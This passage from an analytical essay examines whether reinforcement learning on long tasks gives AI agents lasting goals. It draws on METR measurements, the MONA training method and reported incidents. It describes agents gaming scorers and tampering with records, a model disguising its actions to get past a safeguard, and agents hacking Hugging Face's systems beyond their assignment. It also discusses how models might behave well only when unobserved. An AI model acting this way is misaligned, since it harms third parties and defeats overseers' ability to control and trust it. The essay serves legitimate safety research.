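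Training against bad behaviour could then have mixed effects. Developers could test whether an agent will give up some of this week's score for a later advantage, and penalise it whenever it does. The penalty works against the lasting goal itself if the model does not recognise the test, but a model that does recognise it may learn to make the trade only when nobody is checking. Cotra makes the same point about warning signs, arguing that if Magma catches Alex attempting to seize control and responds only with a large penalty, it may select for patience.

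Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) put these possibilities into a common framework, which they call the behavioural selection model. They treat a trained system as a collection of tendencies, each of which gains influence when the behaviour it produces leads developers or the training algorithm to select it. A motive does well if it leads to selected behaviour, whatever else it might lead to. Applied to the week-long software project, this gives several candidates:

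| What drives the agent | Why training might select it | What it does with access that remains after scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patchwork of habits and narrow motives | together they cover the training tasks well | nothing systematic |
| Following instructions | raters and tests usually reward it | waits for the next instruction |
| A high score this week | it fits the reward exactly | nothing, since the score is final |
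| A lasting goal, combined with an understanding of training | good scores now help it later | uses the access for its goal |

Selection does not distinguish between these motives where they produce the same scores, so the framework also takes into account what the network was like beforehand, including which motives are simple and which are common in pre-training text. This seems the right way to read Shah's objection. Short episodes make long-term goals less likely by removing the direct incentive for them, but how likely they remain depends on features of networks that nobody can yet measure well. All four claims also have to be true. If each of the last two had a 50% chance given everything before it, the chance of both would be 25%, which is high enough to justify precautions but too low to call the result a default.

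### What researchers conclude about training

In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), Nadav Brandes accepts RLHF that makes a language model more helpful, because he thinks it adds little ability. He worries about "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems, because it trains the model to plan ahead and makes strategic behaviour useful. It also weakens two protections. A model trained only to predict human text has little pressure to exceed human ability, while a reward for solutions keeps favouring improvement beyond that level. And once a reward depends on the final answer, the written reasoning no longer has to reflect how the model reached it.

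Brandes would rather build complex systems by linking many calls to an ordinary language model, so that people can read what passes between them. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning can help with this. If a weak model reaches a given level of ability by reasoning at length in words, people can inspect more of its work than if a much larger model reached the same level inside the network. Brandes rejected the comparison at equal ability, arguing that the first priority should be to avoid reaching a dangerous level at all. Another commenter pointed out that people want systems that do their work for them, so a ban on capability-driven training would be very hard to achieve. Developers have since made such training standard.

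The distinction is also less sharp than Brandes suggests, because RLHF rewards some looking ahead too, within a reply or across a whole conversation. The length of the episode and the reliability of the reward seem to matter more than whether developers intended to increase ability.

Defenders of RLHF research accept that human raters will struggle to judge the work of much more capable systems, and that a model could behave well until it no longer had to. But they argue that methods meant to solve these problems, such as giving raters AI assistance, also depend on learning from costly human judgments, so somebody had to get the basic version working first. They also argue that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that supervised training on good conversations would have produced much of the same commercial benefit. Critics reply that ChatGPT set off a race and that RLHF was a large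 part of its success. The defenders think existing arguments make deceptive alignment plausible despite simple countermeasures, but don't justify 90% confidence in it.

A third response changes the learning signal itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shah, proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, in 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $t$ gets credit for everything that follows:

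$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots$$

MONA gives it credit only for

$$r_t + a_t$$

where $a_t$ is an overseer's judgement, without waiting for the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The optimisation is myopic because later rewards never flow back to earlier steps. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer thinks about the future.

In one MONA experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the reward depends on whether the program passes. Suppose the program passes strict tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training gives strict tests an average return of 0.6 and trivial tests a return of 1, so the model learns to make its later task easier by writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the tests is only the overseer's rating of them, perhaps 0.8 for strict tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. The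 model therefore learns to write strict tests and then tries to write a program that passes them.

The researchers also used a loan-review task, in which a model could pass itself forbidden information in coded form, and a simple game in which an agent could block the camera monitoring it. In all three settings, ordinary reinforcement learning found the multi-step trick, and MONA prevented it without requiring the overseer to detect it. The researchers built these small settings to contain such a trick, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't show how well it would work on a month of real research.

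MONA addresses the claim that long tasks select for pursuing ends over many steps, because it does not reward a plan merely for succeeding. But that selection also makes agents useful. Ordinary training can discover a strange-looking first move that leads to an excellent result a week later, while MONA can discover it only if the overseer sees its value in advance. A developer who uses MONA therefore gives up some strategies that people would not have thought of, including good ones. MONA also does not remove any planning the model learned from text, and a single step can still be long enough to contain a plan.

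## What models trained on long tasks have done

By 2026, agents were working on tasks long enough to test parts of this argument. Benchmarks and developers' own records provide evidence about competence over long tasks. Evidence about long-term goals comes mainly from a few incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely cited measure of competence over long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, usually by paying professionals to attempt it. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve of the form

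$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

$P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

Suppose $h$ is four hours and $b$ is 1. The agent then completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Someone who needed 98% reliability could use it only for tasks of up to about five minutes. METR does not report horizons at such high reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

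An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent usually works for much less than four hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a measured horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, so a regular employee would often be faster.

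METR (2026) published the first five values in the table in January. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the earlier and later values are not strictly comparable.

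| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | roughly 16 hours | at the edge of what METR can measure |

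The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every four and a half months. The rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data put almost no upper limit on its horizon. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate was, and that Rein's colleagues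 urged people not to rely on it too heavily.

Increasing the horizon by the same factor may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the early growth looks less impressive on this analysis, but the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not.

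In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The models were weaker where success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

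All of this is evidence about competence, not about lasting goals.

### Research projects and everyday work

METR also gave agents a long research project with no fixed endpoint, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible and have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that a further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six models start from a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

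At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would gain about 4%. Agents were better value than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best model. The human rate is very uncertain, partly because contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. But the result suggests that agents can make useful improvements quickly and then run out of good ideas sooner than people do.

An unreleased OpenAI model did better in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. It found a new way of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, and several later record-setting entries cited its submission. The model had also disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. These are single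 successes with no published count of failures, so they don't show how reliably the model can produce such results.

OpenAI's records of its own research work give a better idea of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed tasks without human help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
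| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have assigned different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures. If the tasks became harder, the table understates the improvement.

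TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il tirocinante di ricerca AI è realtà* reports that in the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", but researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

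These success rates are lower than METR's horizons would lead us to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, so by METR's curve it should have a better than even chance of completing tasks of four to eight hours. In October, OpenAI's agents working alone completed only about a third of such tasks. The models and tasks differ, but METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is widening. It calculates that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than people had forecast from METR's chart.

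Imperfect agents can still speed up research when people check their work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a November 2026 study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions.

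### The share due to reinforcement learning

None of these figures isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning on long tasks should improve all of these, but so could a better base model. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with progress in coding and mathematics but does not estimate how much of that progress it caused.

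Models do best on tasks where a program can check the result, which are also the tasks where developers can most easily supply rewards. This suggests that training on those rewards contributed to the models' strengths. However, METR's older tasks all had automatic scoring, and the web contains a lot of code for pre-training, so a model might have shown some of this pattern without that training.

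There is very little public evidence comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training from the same base model for the leading commercial models. The six-point gain in Alibaba's runs on software projects comes closer to such a comparison, but it measures only one stage of training and excludes whatever earlier reinforcement learning contributed.

### When cheating spreads beyond training

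Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as editing a failing test. It is relevant to a model's goals if learning to cheat on one kind of task also makes the model behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this effect in an Anthropic study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites their study alongside *School of Reward Hacks*, in which hacking harmless tasks also led to broader misalignment.

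According to Marks and colleagues' account of characters, a model rewarded for cheating in training may come to portray someone who cheats. This would explain harmful behaviour in situations without tests, which a narrow habit of making tests pass would not. It does not require a lasting goal, because a dishonest character can behave badly in one conversation after another without working towards anything.

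Their account also suggests why inoculation prompting could help. Developers tell the model to misbehave during training, and the model then behaves better in tests without that instruction. A character that takes a shortcut because it was told to is not necessarily dishonest. *Conditional misalignment* warns, though, that common remedies can hide the problem behind contextual triggers, so a model might pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the training in which it learned to cheat.

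Older experiments found a related effect without language-model training. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, trained small agents to collect points in text adventure games. These agents behaved less ethically than agents that chose actions at random, because deception and harm often earned points. Learning to use harmful means to earn points is a weaker tendency than wanting power for its own sake.

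### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had to pause internal use of its long-running model because it often kept trying to get past restrictions, sometimes by looking for a way out of the closed environment in which it ran. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user.

The speedrun entry was one such case. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this. In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them, although they were private. When a safeguard stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It wrote openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was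 avoiding the safeguard.

The first case looks most like over-eager pursuit of a task. The model had two conflicting instructions, followed the wrong one and treated the restriction as another obstacle. It published a good idea under its own company's name, which is hard to explain as an attempt to gain something for later. The second case is closer to reward-seeking, because a copied solution could pass without the work the user wanted. A goal of producing accepted solutions, learned in training, would also fit. The model was open about what it did, which counts somewhat against a hidden long-term plan, though a model could also be open because it predicts no objection.

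OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. Training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer, which suggests that some of the bad behaviour came from forgetting what the user had said. Forgetting cannot explain a case in which a model wrote that it was getting round a safeguard.

OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, gave users a better view of long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI published no success rates for these changes and made several of them together, so it is unclear how much the model itself had changed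 and how much the monitor was restraining it.

Persistence can also cause harm in models that weren't trained to be persistent. Pan gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated tasks in which actions sometimes failed. The models used the error messages to recover, but the more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. Each failure rules out an ordinary approach and leaves more unusual ones. An agent that works for days will meet far more failures than one that works for minutes, so some of the unsafe behavior may come just from running a model for longer.

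### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence about motives comes from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

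OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the incident for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Each agent had to break into a given piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which would make the task impossible for many agents. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

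Cotra, who wrote the story about Alex, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked. She had assumed that they were after the answers, which they already had. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the correct data for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail them for using a shortcut. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

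Wijk and colleagues looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
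| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

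The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A commenter on Cotra's essay suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, which is plausible only if "the task" means getting a pass. A few agents held back on ethical grounds, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

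Reward-seeking explains more of the behaviour. An agent aiming only to retrieve the data could have stopped once it had the data. These agents spent days working out what an imagined scorer would accept, and some tried to alter the records of their own actions to satisfy it. Their reasoning about tampering was about the automatic scorer, and they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is close to Shah's prediction that models would learn to seek a high score in the near term. Turner proposed a different test, in which an agent must choose between honest success and a higher score. These agents never faced that choice because their task was impossible, so the honest course was to report failure.

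An agent that seeks only its own score has no reason to risk its run to help others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their attempts, because the results might help other agents. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. One agent that still expected to pass deleted its experiment shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk too high. But at least one volunteer still had a very large budget left, and it hesitated until others persuaded it.

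Some agents tried to help others even though their own runs were about to end, which is the closest thing here to a beyond-episode goal. They passed on their findings before stopping, and one set up a signal for the others although it noted that it would never see the result. Cotra stresses that the agents' projects continued through several agent "lifetimes". She considers the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside a company, and thinks agents may soon be able to keep a hidden operation running there.

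But the projects had a narrower aim than that. The agents were trying to pass a particular test or help others pass it, and the investigators did not report that the agents had plans for anything after the test. Each newcomer also read about the aim in earlier messages, so it did not have to be in the network's weights. Newcomers may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of the helpfulness. The models in *Inherited Goal Drift* similarly continued what earlier agents had begun.

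A group of agents can therefore pursue an aim for longer than any of its members exists, even if each member only does what its peers seem to want. This makes it less certain that lasting goals in the weights explain the group's behavior. It does little to reduce the danger, because 700 agents broke into another company's systems whatever the explanation.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

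The agents' motives in these incidents are uncertain, mainly because several conditions coincided. The agents were trying to pass, the scorer recorded passes, and access gained for one purpose could be used for another. Researchers could change these conditions one at a time in a closed copy of the situation.

| Change | Over-eager pursuit of the task | Reward-seeking | A goal that outlasts the task |
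| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent gets frequent reminders of the user's limits, which the scorer ignores | it mostly keeps to them | it breaks them when that raises the score | it breaks them when that serves the goal and seems safe |
| The user still wants the work, but nothing will be scored | it works as hard as before | it loses interest in the scorer and may work less | it works if that helps it later |
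| The work is finished and the score final, but access remains | it stops | it stops | it keeps or uses the access |

The last row is the most informative about lasting goals, but an agent that suspects a test might not use the access. Researchers would therefore need many realistic variations, and would need to check the agent's reasoning or activations for signs that it recognised the tests. They would also need to remove the other agents' messages in some runs. If the agents then stopped helping others, the messages probably caused that behaviour.

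Such experiments would identify a motive but not how training had produced it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants outside researchers to be able to run the models in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The researchers could also train models without parts of the data and compare the resulting behaviour. For example, if models trained without tasks that reward collaboration still risked their own runs for others, those tasks could not be the whole explanation.

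The scope of the July investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. Records from that period could show whether the boards had helped agents earn reward, in which case training may have reinforced their use. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.
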